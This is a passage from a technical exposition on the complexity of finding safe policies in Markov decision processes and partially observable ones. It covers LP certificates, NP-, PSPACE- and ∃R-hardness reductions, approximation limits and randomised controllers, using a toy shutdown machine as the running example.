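
These are the inequalities of the linear program. Any numbers that satisfy them are lower bounds on the accident probability, so every policy has an accident with probability at least 0.11 and is safe with probability at most 0.89. The exact minimum accident probability is 1/9, but the numbers don't have to be optimal, since 0.11 is enough to rule out a safety probability of 0.9.

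Linear programming duality explains why four lines cover all policies. Take any policy, and let y(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s before the run ends. The agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry, so for every state s in which the run continues

Σ y(s, a) = [s = s₀] + Σ P(s′, a, s)·y(s′, a),

where the first sum runs over actions a, the second over states s′ and actions a, and the bracket is 1 for the initial state and 0 otherwise. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling interpret the same kind of variables, for discounted costs, as a flow through the states. If b(s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s directly into Bad, the policy's accident probability is Σ y(s, a)·b(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

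Now multiply the inequality for each pair of s and a by y(s, a), which is never negative, and add up all the results. Because of the flow equation, every x cancels except the one for the initial state. What remains is

x(s₀) ≤ Σ y(s, a)·b(s, a),

and the right-hand side is the policy's accident probability. The argument never uses how the policy chooses its actions, so it also covers policies with memory and randomisation.

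This shows that a certificate is never wrong. By duality, one also exists whenever no flow meets the threshold, because the largest x(s₀) that the inequalities allow equals the smallest accident probability that any flow achieves. For the worn machine, the best policy presses A in state 1 an expected 10/9 times and B in state 2 an expected 8/9 times. Its accident probability is 0.1·10/9 = 1/9, which is also the largest possible x(1). A flow also determines a policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the total flow out of s.

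Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, derive such certificates from Farkas' lemma, a duality result about whether linear inequalities have a solution. Their certificates cover both strict and non-strict thresholds, while finite sets of bad paths do not always cover both.

A designer can also use the numbers to find the cause. Funke and colleagues prove that the part of the environment formed by the states with positive numbers is enough to establish the bound. In the worn machine, this part contains only state 1, so the designer can see that improving state 2 would not help. Finding the smallest such part is NP-complete, even in a Markov chain without loops.

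### When a run may last forever

The derivation assumes that every run eventually ends, whatever the policy. If the agent can wait, the inequalities may lead to a false conclusion. In a state where waiting changes nothing, the inequality for waiting is x ≤ x, so x = 1 can satisfy every inequality even though an agent that waits forever never has an accident. Funke and colleagues exclude this case by first merging groups of states in which the agent can stay forever.

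Chatterjee and colleagues handle it with the distance bound described earlier, which now has to hold for every action. The bound r(s) is 0 in Bad. In any other state, it must be at least 1 plus the smallest r among the possible next states, whichever action the agent takes. It must also be finite wherever x(s) is positive. From any state with positive x, every policy therefore has some chance of an accident within a bounded number of steps, so no policy can stay in such states forever without an accident. For the worn machine, r(1) = 1 works because either button may cause an accident at once. In state 2, button B leads to a safe shutdown, so r(2) must be infinite, which is allowed because x(2) = 0. If the agent can wait in a state s and remain there, r(s) would have to be at least r(s) + 1, so it can't be finite and x(s) has to be 0.

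Their experiments show that this is practical for medium-sized models. They ran Storm on 447 benchmark instances with a limit of 15 minutes each, and at least one of two methods produced a valid certificate for 396. One method was policy iteration with exact fractions, where producing the certificate usually took at most twice as long as an ordinary run. The other was interval iteration with directed rounding and an extra smoothing step. Without these precautions, rounding errors in interval iteration led to many invalid certificates, which the checker detected. Certificates for models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute to compute, but computations for models with more than ten million states usually timed out. The formally verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states, and much of that time was spent reading the files.

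*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to several requirements at once, for example that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. The requirements can also concern the whole infinite run, such as returning to a state infinitely often. With several requirements, a deterministic memoryless policy may not be enough. If a robot can choose only once between two rooms and must end up in each with probability at least 0.4, it has to choose at random.

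A certificate depends on the transition table being correct, and the verified checker of Chatterjee and colleagues doesn't cover the step that builds the table from a higher-level model. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that when the transition probabilities are unknown, samples alone can't certify, for every MDP, that the agent reaches its goal with probability 1. However many samples there are, a dangerous transition may be too rare to appear among them. A known lower bound on the positive transition probabilities makes certification possible.

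### Small policies bring the gap back

An optimal memoryless policy lists an action for every state. An operator might want something shorter that fits on a small device or is easier to read. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk limit the number of steps in a plan. Each step specifies a single action, and the state that follows determines which step comes next. The finite-state controllers described earlier differ because a single node can hold a different action for every observation, so one node is enough in an MDP.

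Under such a limit, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is NP-complete, even though the agent sees the state and the environment lists every state explicitly. The problem is in NP because the plan is short and easy to check. To prove hardness, Littman and colleagues translate formulas like those in 3-SAT into environments. Each formula has n variables and m clauses, which are conditions of any length.

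The environment first draws one of the formula's m clauses at random. The agent then assigns true or false to each of the n variables in order, and it reaches the goal if its assignment makes the drawn clause true. The plan may have n + 2 steps, just enough for a start action, one assignment to each variable and an end action. The agent can see which clause the environment drew, but the plan is too short to include different assignments for different clauses, so it must use the same one for all of them. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, some plan reaches the goal with probability 1. Otherwise every plan fails for at least one clause and succeeds with probability at most 1 − 1/m.

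With 2n + 2 steps, one for each action, the problem becomes trivial. The plan can then include both values of every variable, and the agent can choose a suitable assignment after seeing the clause. In an environment built from "x₁ or not x₂" and "not x₁ or x₃", the agent could set x₁ to true for the first clause and to false for the second. A five-step plan must use the same value of x₁ for both clauses.

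Littman and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a plan with loops may have at least as many steps as there are actions, or as there are states, the existence problem is P-complete. The algorithm uses the linear program to find an optimal memoryless policy, then turns it into a plan. If the plan has one step for each action, it always moves to the step whose action the policy prescribes for the current state. If it has one step for each state, it moves to the step for the current state. The problem remains P-complete if the plan may be large but must finish within a given number of steps, so a limit on running time doesn't have the same effect as a limit on size.

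Limiting the size of a plan has much the same effect as hiding the state. States that share a step of the plan get the same action, just as states that share an observation do under a deterministic memoryless policy. In the original shutdown machine with a visible state, a one-step plan must always press A or always press B. Its safety probability is 0, the same as for a deterministic memoryless agent that can't tell the two states apart. With two steps, the agent can follow the optimal policy, and its safety probability is 1. The environment fixes which hidden states are grouped together, but the designer of a small plan can choose which states share a step, so searching for a small plan includes searching for a good grouping.

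The certificates also no longer cover every negative answer. Numbers x that rule out every policy rule out every small plan too. But when the formula has no satisfying assignment, every small plan fails while a larger one succeeds with probability 1, so no such numbers exist. Another kind of short proof could cover every negative answer only if NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose negative answers have short witnesses, and most complexity theorists doubt that it does.

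## Deterministic policies with limited memory or limited time

The linear program for MDPs works because the agent can choose an action for each state separately. If several states share an observation, an agent without memory must use the same action in all of them, and the best action in one may cause an accident in another. Checking a given policy is still as easy, but deciding whether a safe deterministic policy exists becomes NP-complete if the policy's memory is limited, and PSPACE-complete if the agent may use its whole history over a limited number of steps.

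### Guess and check

The usual argument that an existence problem is in NP has two premises:

1. If the class contains a safe enough policy, it contains one with a description of polynomial length, measured against the size of the environment.
2. An algorithm can check such a policy in polynomial time.

A safe policy is then a short witness that the answer is yes. Researchers call this argument "guess and check", although no real program guesses the policy.

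With 20 observations and four actions, there are 4^20 deterministic memoryless policies, about a trillion, but each one fits into 40 bits. Both premises hold because each policy has this short description and can be checked by solving the equations of the Markov chain it induces.

For a deterministic controller with k nodes, the two tables have k·|Z| entries each, where |Z| is the number of observations. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) gives the same argument for controllers of polynomial size: guess the controller, then solve a system of linear equations. The size limit is needed because, if the input could state k in binary, 30 bits would allow a billion nodes, and the tables would be far longer than the input. Bounded memory adds nothing fundamentally new to the memoryless case because, as *My Brain is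 Full* (2013) points out, a policy with k memory states is a memoryless policy for a larger environment, in which each state combines an original state with a memory state.

A time-dependent policy uses the current observation and the number of steps taken so far. It suits a finite horizon, where safety means avoiding an accident during the first H steps. The policy is a table with H·|Z| entries, so its length is polynomial if the horizon counts as H symbols of input, the convention Bovy and colleagues follow. To check the table, they compute the probability of each state at each step from 1 to H in turn. If C is a common denominator of all the numbers in the input, the probabilities at step t have denominator C^(2t+1), so their length grows only in proportion to t.

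Time-dependent policies gain nothing from randomisation. A run uses each entry of the table at most once, so with the rest of the table fixed, the safety probability is a weighted average of the results for the individual actions. Replacing the random choice with the best of these actions can't lower the safety probability, and the designer can do this for one entry after another. The argument fails for memoryless policies, which may use the same entry many times in one run, so tossing a coin can help an agent without memory, as it does in the shutdown machine. A deterministic policy with a clock can press A first and B second.

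Some policy classes are so small that an algorithm doesn't need to guess a policy. Vlassis and colleagues mention the deterministic blind controller, which repeats one action forever. There is one such controller per action, so a program can check them all in polynomial time.

### A hidden clause

These problems are in NP because a policy can be guessed and then checked. Translating 3-SAT into them shows that they are also as hard as any problem in NP. The environment used here is a slight variation on one that Lusena and colleagues describe. As in the proof about small plans in MDPs, chance first draws one of the formula's m clauses, and the agent then sets the formula's n variables to true or false in order. This time the agent doesn't learn which clause was drawn, because the display shows only the current variable. The run ends safely if at least one setting makes the drawn clause true,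 and in an accident otherwise.

The environment has n·m + n + 3 states, because it tracks only the current variable, the drawn clause and whether that clause is already true. The display shows the same sequence whichever clause is drawn, so the agent learns nothing about the clause, however much it remembers. A deterministic agent therefore always gives the same n answers, which assign true or false to each variable. Its safety probability is the fraction of clauses that this assignment makes true, so some policy is safe with probability 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This holds for memoryless policies, controllers and time-dependent policies, so all three existence problems are NP-hard by the same construction.

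Take the three clauses "x₁ or x₂", "not x₁ or x₃" and "not x₂ or not x₃". The environment has 15 states, and there are eight assignments:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Clause that fails | Safety probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | true | third | 2/3 |
| true | true | false | second | 2/3 |
| true | false | true | none | 1 |
| true | false | false | second | 2/3 |
| false | true | true | third | 2/3 |
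| false | true | false | none | 1 |
| false | false | true | first | 2/3 |
| false | false | false | first | 2/3 |

Checking a policy requires working out one row of the truth table, while deciding whether a perfectly safe policy exists may require working out every row. Each added variable doubles the number of rows. With 300 variables and 1,200 three-term clauses, a check examines at most 3,600 terms, but the table has about 2·10^90 rows.

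Now add the clauses "x₁ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₃". Each rules out one of the two perfect rows, so the best policy is safe with probability 4/5. The eight rows prove this, but in general nobody knows a short proof that no row is perfect. (Clauses with two terms keep the example small. Formulas made up entirely of such clauses are easy to decide, so the hardness proof needs clauses with three.)

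A fast method for deciding whether a good enough policy exists could also be used to find one, a fact Lusena and colleagues use in one of their proofs. The search fixes an action for the first observation and runs the method to decide whether a good enough policy still exists. If none does, it tries another action. Otherwise, it moves on to the next observation. With 20 observations and four actions, choosing an action for every observation takes at most 80 runs. Deciding and finding are therefore about equally hard for these policies.

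### When memory makes the question easier

For memoryless policies, Lusena and colleagues also give an environment that has no randomness and does not need a hidden clause. The run goes through the clauses in order. The display shows the first variable of the current clause. If the agent's answer makes the clause true, the run moves on to the next clause. Otherwise, the display shows the next variable of the same clause. An accident happens when the agent has answered every variable in a clause without making it true.

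A deterministic memoryless agent gives the same answer each time x₁ appears. It gets through all the clauses if its answers satisfy the formula and has an accident otherwise, so every such policy has a safety probability of 0 or 1. Deciding whether a safe memoryless policy exists is therefore NP-hard even without randomness.

An agent that counts its steps can avoid an accident in every such environment, because it knows which clause it has reached and can give the answer that clause requires, even if it gave the opposite answer before. For the five clauses above, every deterministic memoryless policy is certain to have an accident, while a time-dependent policy can be certain to avoid one. Deciding whether a safe policy exists in these environments is therefore trivial when time-dependent policies are allowed, although it is NP-complete when only deterministic memoryless policies are.

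For time-dependent policies, the difficulty also depends on the threshold. If the safety probability only has to exceed 0, a program can use an ordinary graph search to look for a single path of H steps that avoids Bad, and the policy can take the actions along that path. For memoryless policies, the problem is NP-complete even at this threshold, because the path may require two different actions for the same observation.

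### Whole histories and quantified formulas

An agent with perfect memory can react to everything it has seen, so its policy is a tree that branches at every step, with one branch for each possible observation. Lusena and colleagues calculate that such a policy has c + c² + … + cⁿ entries for c observations and n steps. For two observations and 50 steps, that is about 2.25·10^15 entries, whereas a table of 20,000 transition probabilities can describe an environment with 100 states and two actions.

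Guess and check no longer works, since the witness may be too long to write down. The existence problem is still in PSPACE, because a program can explore the tree without storing all of it. For the current history, the program keeps a list w, where w(s) is the probability that the run has produced this history and reached state s without an accident. At each step it tries every action, adds up the best results for all possible next observations, and keeps the largest sum. After H steps, the result is the sum of the entries in w. The program stores one list and one running total for each step of the current branch, which takes polynomial memory. The running time is roughly (|A|·|Z|)^H.

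In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is also PSPACE-hard. Their proof replaces 3-SAT, which is only about whether suitable values exist, with quantified formulas. These alternate between "there is" and "for every": there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃, and so on, such that all the clauses are true. Lusena and colleagues describe this as a game in which player 1 sets the "there is" variables, player 2 sets the "for every" variables, and player 1 wins if the formula is true. Deciding whether player 1 has a winning strategy is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

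The agent plays as player 1, and random draws replace player 2. As before, the environment first draws a hidden clause at random. When a "for every" variable comes up, a coin toss sets its value and the display shows the result. Every combination of a clause and a sequence of tosses has positive probability, so a single combination that leads to an unsafe outcome brings the safety probability below 1. A policy with safety probability 1 therefore exists exactly when player 1 can win against every sequence of tosses.

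For the three-clause formula, the order of the choices changes the answer. In one order, the agent chooses x₁, a coin decides x₂, and the agent then chooses x₃. Whatever the agent chooses for x₁, it can satisfy all three clauses after one outcome of the toss but only two after the other. Its best safety probability is 5/6, so the answer at α = 1 is no. If the coin decides x₂ first, the agent can satisfy every clause by setting x₁ and x₃ to the opposite of x₂, so the answer is yes.

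The second policy is a small tree with two branches. With 50 coin tosses there are 2^50 sequences, and the agent may need a different plan for each. In some cases a compact rule like "the opposite of x₂" describes all the plans. This can't work in general unless NP equals PSPACE, because if every case with a safe policy had one that was short and quick to check, that policy would be an NP witness.

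Checking still takes time polynomial in the length of its input, because a program can visit each entry in the tree once and add up the probabilities. But the input now includes the tree, so a check that takes 2.25·10^15 steps is polynomial in the size of the policy and exponential in the horizon of the POMDP. With two actions and two observations, the search takes about 4^H steps, which is also polynomial in the size of the tree (roughly its square). The two problems look far apart when the checking problem has a huge policy in its input and the existence problem has only the environment. "Easy to check" therefore helps an engineer only if the policy is also small.

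### Which observations cause the branching

Between MDPs and general POMDPs there are environments in which the agent sees something, but not enough to make the tree grow out of control. Bovy and colleagues go through several such classes for a finite horizon and policies that may use the full history:

| Environment | What some best policy needs to store | Existence problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
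| MDP | an action for each state and step | in P |
| Blind: the agent sees nothing | an action for each step | NP-complete |
| Deterministic: only the initial state is random | an action for each step and each group of initial states still possible | NP-complete |
| Semi-observable: each state shows itself with some probability, and otherwise the agent sees nothing | an action for each last seen state, the step when it appeared and the current step | NP-complete |
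| Revealing: each state shows itself with some positive probability, and otherwise the agent gets an ordinary observation | possibly an action for every history | PSPACE-complete |

In the first four classes, at least one optimal policy is short. In the deterministic class, each initial state leads to a single run once the policy is fixed, so 100 initial states can produce at most 100 different histories. The agent may start out very unsure of its state, but each observation can only split the remaining candidates into smaller groups.

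The semi-observable case is less obvious, because 50 steps with 100 states allow more than 10^100 possible sequences of observations. But once the agent observes a state, everything before it becomes irrelevant. The agent then sees nothing until the next state appears, so the time since the last sighting determines which actions a deterministic policy has taken in between. A table with at most about 250,000 entries is therefore enough. In a revealing environment, the ordinary observations between sightings can differ from run to run, so the tree of possible histories branches again.

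Planning remains hard even when the agent sees the state with probability 1/2 at each step. The proof of hardness uses a threshold that allows no failure. The agent still has a small chance of never seeing the state, in which case it has to follow a fixed sequence of actions, as in a blind environment. To be safe with probability 1, it must be safe in this case too, so the sequence has to encode a satisfying assignment. Bovy and colleagues use the same argument with quantified formulas for revealing environments. Over 50 steps, the chance of never seeing the state is below 10^−15. The answer can therefore depend on a difference in safety too small for any operator to notice, which suggests asking only for a policy that is close to the best.

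For time-dependent policies that use only the current observation, the existence problem is NP-complete for every class in the table except MDPs. It is also NP-complete for general POMDPs if the agent has a clock and a limited number of memory states.

### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

Lusena and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for finding memoryless policies can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value, however small. In the environment that goes through the clauses in order, a deterministic policy is either perfectly safe or certain to have an accident. So an algorithm that guarantees even 1% of the best safety probability must return a perfectly safe policy whenever one exists. Running the algorithm and checking its output would then solve 3-SAT.

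The same environment also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a memoryless policy at least as good as the average of all memoryless policies, unless P = NP. If one assignment in a billion satisfies the formula, the average safety probability is one in a billion, and only a policy that is always safe reaches it. Drawing policies at random gives this average in the long run, but nearly every policy drawn has zero probability of staying safe.

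For time-dependent policies, the hidden-clause environment alone does not rule out a good approximation, because an unsatisfiable formula with 1,000 clauses may still allow a safety probability of 0.999. Lusena and colleagues enlarge the difference by chaining m² copies of the environment, each with a new hidden clause, and requiring the agent to get through all of them. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can repeat the same good answers in every copy and is certain to be safe. If not, it fails in each copy with probability at least 1/m, even if it changes its answers between copies, so its overall safety probability is at most e^(−m). For the five clauses above, 25 copies reduce the safety probability from 0.8 to less than 0.004. Even an algorithm that could only distinguish environments where perfect safety is possible from those where an accident is almost certain would therefore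 solve 3-SAT.

A policy that depends on the full history can be too large for an efficient algorithm to write down, so Lusena and colleagues consider algorithms that only estimate the best value. No such algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of that value in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. The proof starts from a version of quantified formulas, taken from Shamir's work on interactive proofs, in which player 1 wins against random play either almost always or almost never. The agent must then answer questions about the whole formula, one term at a time. An agent with memory could pass by giving contradictory answers, so the environment tracks one randomly chosen variable without the agent knowing which. If the agent contradicts itself on that variable, it earns nothing in any later round. Over enough rounds, cheating adds too little value to make a formula that player 1 almost never wins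 look like one that player 1 almost always wins.

### What the hardness results leave open

These results all concern guarantees that hold for every environment. Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms may still be both fast and close to optimal on many instances. They mention McCallum's well-known maze, where one bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy. For this reason, practical work often searches among small policies. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) describes policies that use only a short window of past observations as a prominent approach.

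Some restricted environments also allow guarantees. Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko showed in 1996 that if at most a fixed number of states share an observation, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal to within a constant. Lusena and colleagues note that this doesn't conflict with their results, because in their constructions many states can share an observation.

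*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) covers a wider class. An environment is ρ-decodable if some rule can guess the state from the current observation alone and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If at most q states share an observation, picking one of them at random gives ρ = 1/q. The shutdown machine is 1/2-decodable, since only two states share the display "running". A linear program finds the largest possible ρ in polynomial time, so a designer can check whether a set of sensors is good enough.

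Their algorithm relies on long runs of wrong guesses being unlikely. With ρ = 1/2, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a thousand. A correct guess would let the agent forget everything before it, but the agent can't tell which guesses are correct. The algorithm therefore keeps the last L observations, actions and guesses and, for each step where the most recent correct guess may have occurred, a rounded probability that it occurred there. The number of such summaries is manageable because L needs to grow only with the logarithm of H/ε, where ε is the permitted loss in expected reward. For fixed ρ, the running time is quasipolynomial, meaning the exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the input size. This is far below exponential but can still be enormous. For n = 1,000, n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2ⁿ.

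The revealing environments in the hardness proof of Bovy and colleagues reveal their state with probability 1/2, so they are 1/2-decodable. Deciding whether some policy meets an exact threshold in these environments is PSPACE-hard, but an algorithm can find a policy within ε = 0.01 of the best in quasipolynomial time. (In the model of Dobson and colleagues, rewards depend on observations, so the last observation has to show whether an accident has happened.) If the operator requires α = 0.95 and the policy found is safe with probability at least 0.95, then a good enough policy exists. If its safety probability is below 0.94, no policy is good enough. If it is between 0.94 and 0.95, the question remains open. A smaller ε narrows that range but requires more computation.

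It is unclear whether such approximations can be computed in polynomial time. Dobson and colleagues cite a proof by Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can run substantially faster than quasipolynomial time, even for a narrower class of environments. Without that assumption, the proof does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

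## Policies that randomise

Guess and check works for deterministic policies with limited memory because each of them has a short description. A randomised policy contains probabilities, which can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, and some of these can't be written out in full. If the probabilities are given as fractions, checking the policy is as easy as checking a deterministic one, but deciding whether a safe randomised policy exists appears to be harder than any problem in NP.

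### What a coin toss can replace

If two states look alike but need different actions, a deterministic agent without memory gets one of them wrong every time, while a randomising agent gets each of them right some of the time. How much randomising helps depends on how harmful a mistake is.

Suppose the goal is to switch off a version of the shutdown machine in which a wrong press does nothing, so B has no effect in state 1 and A has none in state 2. A deterministic memoryless agent presses the same button forever and never succeeds. An agent that tosses a coin before each press succeeds with probability 1, because it eventually presses A in state 1 and later B in state 2. Randomness fully replaces memory here, but only partly on the original machine, because a wrong press there is fatal.

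A controller can also combine memory and randomisation. In a randomised finite-state controller, the current node and observation determine a probability distribution over actions, and a second distribution determines the next node. Junges, Jansen and colleagues note in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) that a little memory together with randomisation can often replace a large memory.

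### The best probability for the shutdown machine

Let p be the probability that a memoryless agent presses A while the display shows "running", and let y₁ and y₂ be its chances of a safe shutdown from states 1 and 2. In state 2 only B is safe, so y₂ = 1 − p. In state 1 the agent has to press A, which leads to state 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing:

y₁ = p·(0.9·y₂ + 0.1·y₁).

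Substituting y₂ and solving for y₁ gives the safety probability

y₁ = 9p(1 − p)/(10 − p).

Substituting q = 10 − p turns the formula into 9·(19 − q − 90/q), which is largest when q + 90/q is smallest. The product of q and 90/q is always 90, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at q = √90 = 3√10. The safety probability is therefore highest at p = 10 − 3√10, or about 0.513, where it equals 171 − 54√10, or about 0.237. The best p is slightly above one half because the agent sometimes needs to press A more than once.

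Every number in the machine's description is a fraction, but the best p is irrational, so no table of fractions describes the best policy exactly. This hardly matters in practice, because an agent that uses p = 0.513 loses less than one ten-millionth in safety. It becomes a problem when the existence question needs an exact yes or no answer.

### When the only witness is irrational

For the shutdown machine, every yes answer still has a rational witness. A threshold given as a fraction can never equal the irrational maximum, so whenever the answer is yes, a range of values of p meets the threshold. At α = 0.2, any p between about 0.314 and 0.709 works. At α = 0.237, the range shrinks to roughly 0.5106 to 0.5158, so a witness needs more digits.

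In other environments, a memoryless policy is safe enough only at one exact probability. For example, suppose a lock takes four presses of A or B, in two pairs. It opens if exactly one of the pairs is A, A, and otherwise an alarm goes off, which counts as the accident. The display never changes, so a memoryless agent presses A with the same probability p each time. Each pair is then A, A with probability p², and the lock opens with probability 2p²(1 − p²). This reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when p = 1/√2. At α = 1/2, the only safe enough memoryless policy therefore uses an irrational probability.

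A witness for this lock could still be short, since "the positive solution of 2p² = 1" identifies p exactly. When many probabilities depend on one another, nobody knows a general way to describe a solution briefly and check it quickly. Even rational solutions can be too long to write out. If x₁ = 1/2 and each later unknown is the square of the one before, then x₃₁ has more than a billion binary digits, although the 31 equations fit on a page.

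### A Markov chain with unknown probabilities

Treating the action probabilities as unknowns makes the search for a policy an algebra problem. A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are polynomials in unknowns called parameters. For the shutdown machine and a memoryless agent, there is one parameter, p. From state 1, the chain moves to state 2 with probability 0.9p, stays in state 1 with probability 0.1p and has an accident with probability 1 − p. From state 2, it has an accident with probability p and shuts down safely with probability 1 − p.

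For a controller with k nodes, the chain's states are again pairs of an environment state and a node, and the entries of the controller's two tables become parameters. Junges and colleagues prove that the permitted values of these parameters give exactly the Markov chains that k-node controllers induce. A safe enough k-node controller therefore exists if and only if some choice of values makes the chain safe enough. Each distribution adds up to 1, so one of its entries is determined by the others, which leaves |Z|·k·(|A|·k − 1) parameters. With 20 observations, four actions and five nodes, there are 1,900 parameters.

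They also prove the converse, that any simple parametric chain can be read as a POMDP with a memoryless agent. In a simple chain, each transition has either a constant probability or the probability x or 1 − x for some parameter x. Each parameter becomes an observation, and x is the probability that the agent chooses one of two actions when it sees that observation. Setting the parameters of a chain and finding a randomised controller are therefore equally hard.

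States that the agent cannot tell apart share a parameter. If the agent could see the machine's state, states 1 and 2 would have separate probabilities p₁ and p₂ of pressing A, and the safety probability would be 9p₁(1 − p₂)/(10 − p₁), which equals 1 when p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. When both states share one p, raising it makes the agent safer in state 1 but less safe in state 2, so the agent has to compromise. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, attribute the difficulty of choosing parameters to trade-offs like this one.

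For a safety threshold, the existence problem becomes a system of polynomial inequalities. The unknowns are the parameters and one number x for each pair, which is an upper bound on the accident probability from there. For the shutdown machine the system is

- 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, x(1) ≥ 0 and x(2) ≥ 0;
- x(1) ≥ 0.9p·x(2) + 0.1p·x(1) + (1 − p);
- x(2) ≥ p;
- x(1) ≤ 1 − α.

The second and third lines are the certificate condition for a fixed policy, so any solution proves that the policy with this p is safe enough. Conversely, if such a policy exists, its true accident probabilities solve the system. Objectives that require reaching a goal need additional conditions, because a solution could otherwise assign success to a state that cannot reach the goal. In their 2020 paper on parametric models, Junges and colleagues give every state a rank and require each state with a positive chance of success to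 have a possible successor that has a lower rank and also a positive chance of success.

The inequalities are linear when the policy is fixed, because p is then a known number, but when p is unknown they contain products of unknowns such as p·x(2). The linear program for MDPs avoids these products by using flows, the expected numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each state. An agent that can't tell states 1 and 2 apart must split its flow between actions in the same proportion in both states, which means y(1, A)·y(2, B) = y(1, B)·y(2, A). This condition also multiplies unknowns, so it can't be a constraint in a linear program.

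### Guessing real numbers

Many problems outside planning lead to the same kind of system. The class ∃R, short for the existential theory of the reals, contains every problem that translates in polynomial time into the question of whether some real numbers satisfy a set of polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) lists the problems known to be complete for ∃R. One is the art gallery problem, which asks whether a given number of guards can see every point of a polygonal room. The guards may stand anywhere in the room, so their coordinates can be any real numbers.

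∃R can also be defined in terms of guessing and checking real numbers. Imagine a computer that stores each real number exactly in a single memory cell and adds, multiplies and compares such numbers in one step. A problem is in ∃R exactly when this machine can guess a witness and check it in polynomial time, provided that the input consists of ordinary bits and the program uses no constants other than 0 and 1. A randomised controller can serve as the witness. No physical computer works this way, so showing that a problem is in ∃R does not show that it is in NP.

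NP is contained in ∃R, because the equation x·(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and polynomials can then express the clauses of a 3-SAT formula. John Canny proved in 1988 that ∃R is contained in PSPACE, so an algorithm can decide whether a real solution exists using polynomial memory. Nobody had proved that ∃R differs from NP when Schaefer and colleagues wrote their survey, although they describe equality as unlikely.

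### An agent that repeats one distribution forever

Even one of the simplest kinds of randomised policy is hard to optimise. A blind randomised controller receives no observations, has no memory and draws its action from the same distribution at every step. Vlassis and colleagues showed in 2012 that the existence problem, which is easy for deterministic blind controllers, becomes NP-hard when the controller may randomise.

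These results are for discounted costs, but they carry over to safety. Discounting by a factor β has the same effect as letting the run end after each step with probability 1 − β. If the run ends in an accident with probability proportional to the cost of its last step, the overall accident probability is proportional to the expected discounted cost.

The proof starts from a network in which every vertex has three neighbours. An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which are neighbours, and deciding whether the network has an independent set with j vertices is NP-complete. In the environment built from this network, the vertices are both the states and the actions, and choosing vertex v moves the agent to v from any state. The agent receives a penalty whenever it chooses its current vertex or one of that vertex's neighbours. The first step adds the same penalty for every policy,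 because the start is uniform and each vertex has the same number of neighbours. After that, the current vertex is a draw from the agent's distribution, so the agent has to minimise the probability that two independent draws from this distribution are equal or adjacent.

If the agent spreads its choices evenly over an independent set of j vertices, two draws clash only when they are equal, which has probability 1/j. Motzkin and Straus's 1965 theorem implies that no distribution can do better than 1/j when j is the size of the largest independent set. To see why, suppose a distribution uses two neighbouring vertices. Moving probability from one to the other changes the clash probability linearly, because the quadratic terms cancel. Moving it in at least one direction therefore doesn't increase the clash probability, and the agent can continue until one of the vertices has no probability left.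 Repeating this leaves an independent set, on which an even spread is best.

In the network formed by a cube's corners and edges, choosing uniformly among all eight corners gives a clash probability of 1/2, since each corner clashes with itself and its three neighbours. Choosing uniformly among four corners, no two of which are adjacent, reduces it to 1/4. In general, some policy achieves a clash probability of at most 1/j exactly when the network has an independent set of j vertices, meaning j vertices with no two adjacent.

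Vlassis and colleagues also give evidence that the problem isn't itself in NP. In another environment, the agent starts in one of n rooms at random and doesn't know which. Each room has its own exit button, the other buttons do nothing there, and every step in room i costs cᵢ. The agent has to divide its presses among the n buttons, pressing more often those that lead out of expensive rooms. With ε = β/(1 − β), the cost of the distribution π is, up to scaling,

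(1/n)·Σ cᵢ/(1 + ε·πᵢ).

The minimum is (Σ√cᵢ)²/(n(n + ε)), and it occurs when 1 + ε·πᵢ is proportional to √cᵢ. In the proof, β is chosen so that every probability πᵢ at this minimum is positive. Some policy therefore keeps the objective at or below d²/(n(n + ε)) if and only if √c₁ + … + √cₙ ≤ d.

Comparing the sum with d can require many digits, because the two can be very close. For example, √99 + √101 is about 19.99975, so a program that rounds to three decimals can't tell it from 20. With more roots the difference can be much smaller, and nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough. In 2024, Schaefer and colleagues reported that many researchers expect the sum-of-square-roots problem to be solvable in polynomial time, but that the best proven upper bound was far above NP. A proof that the existence problem for blind randomised controllers is in NP would put the sum-of-square-roots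 problem in NP too.

The best policy is easy to find in some special environments. Vlassis and colleagues consider the case in which every action is as likely to lead from s to s′ as from s′ to s, and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there. The expected reward is then a convex function of the agent's distribution over actions, so it is highest when one action has probability 1. Randomising therefore doesn't help, and a program can find the best policy by trying each action once.

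### From polynomials to policies

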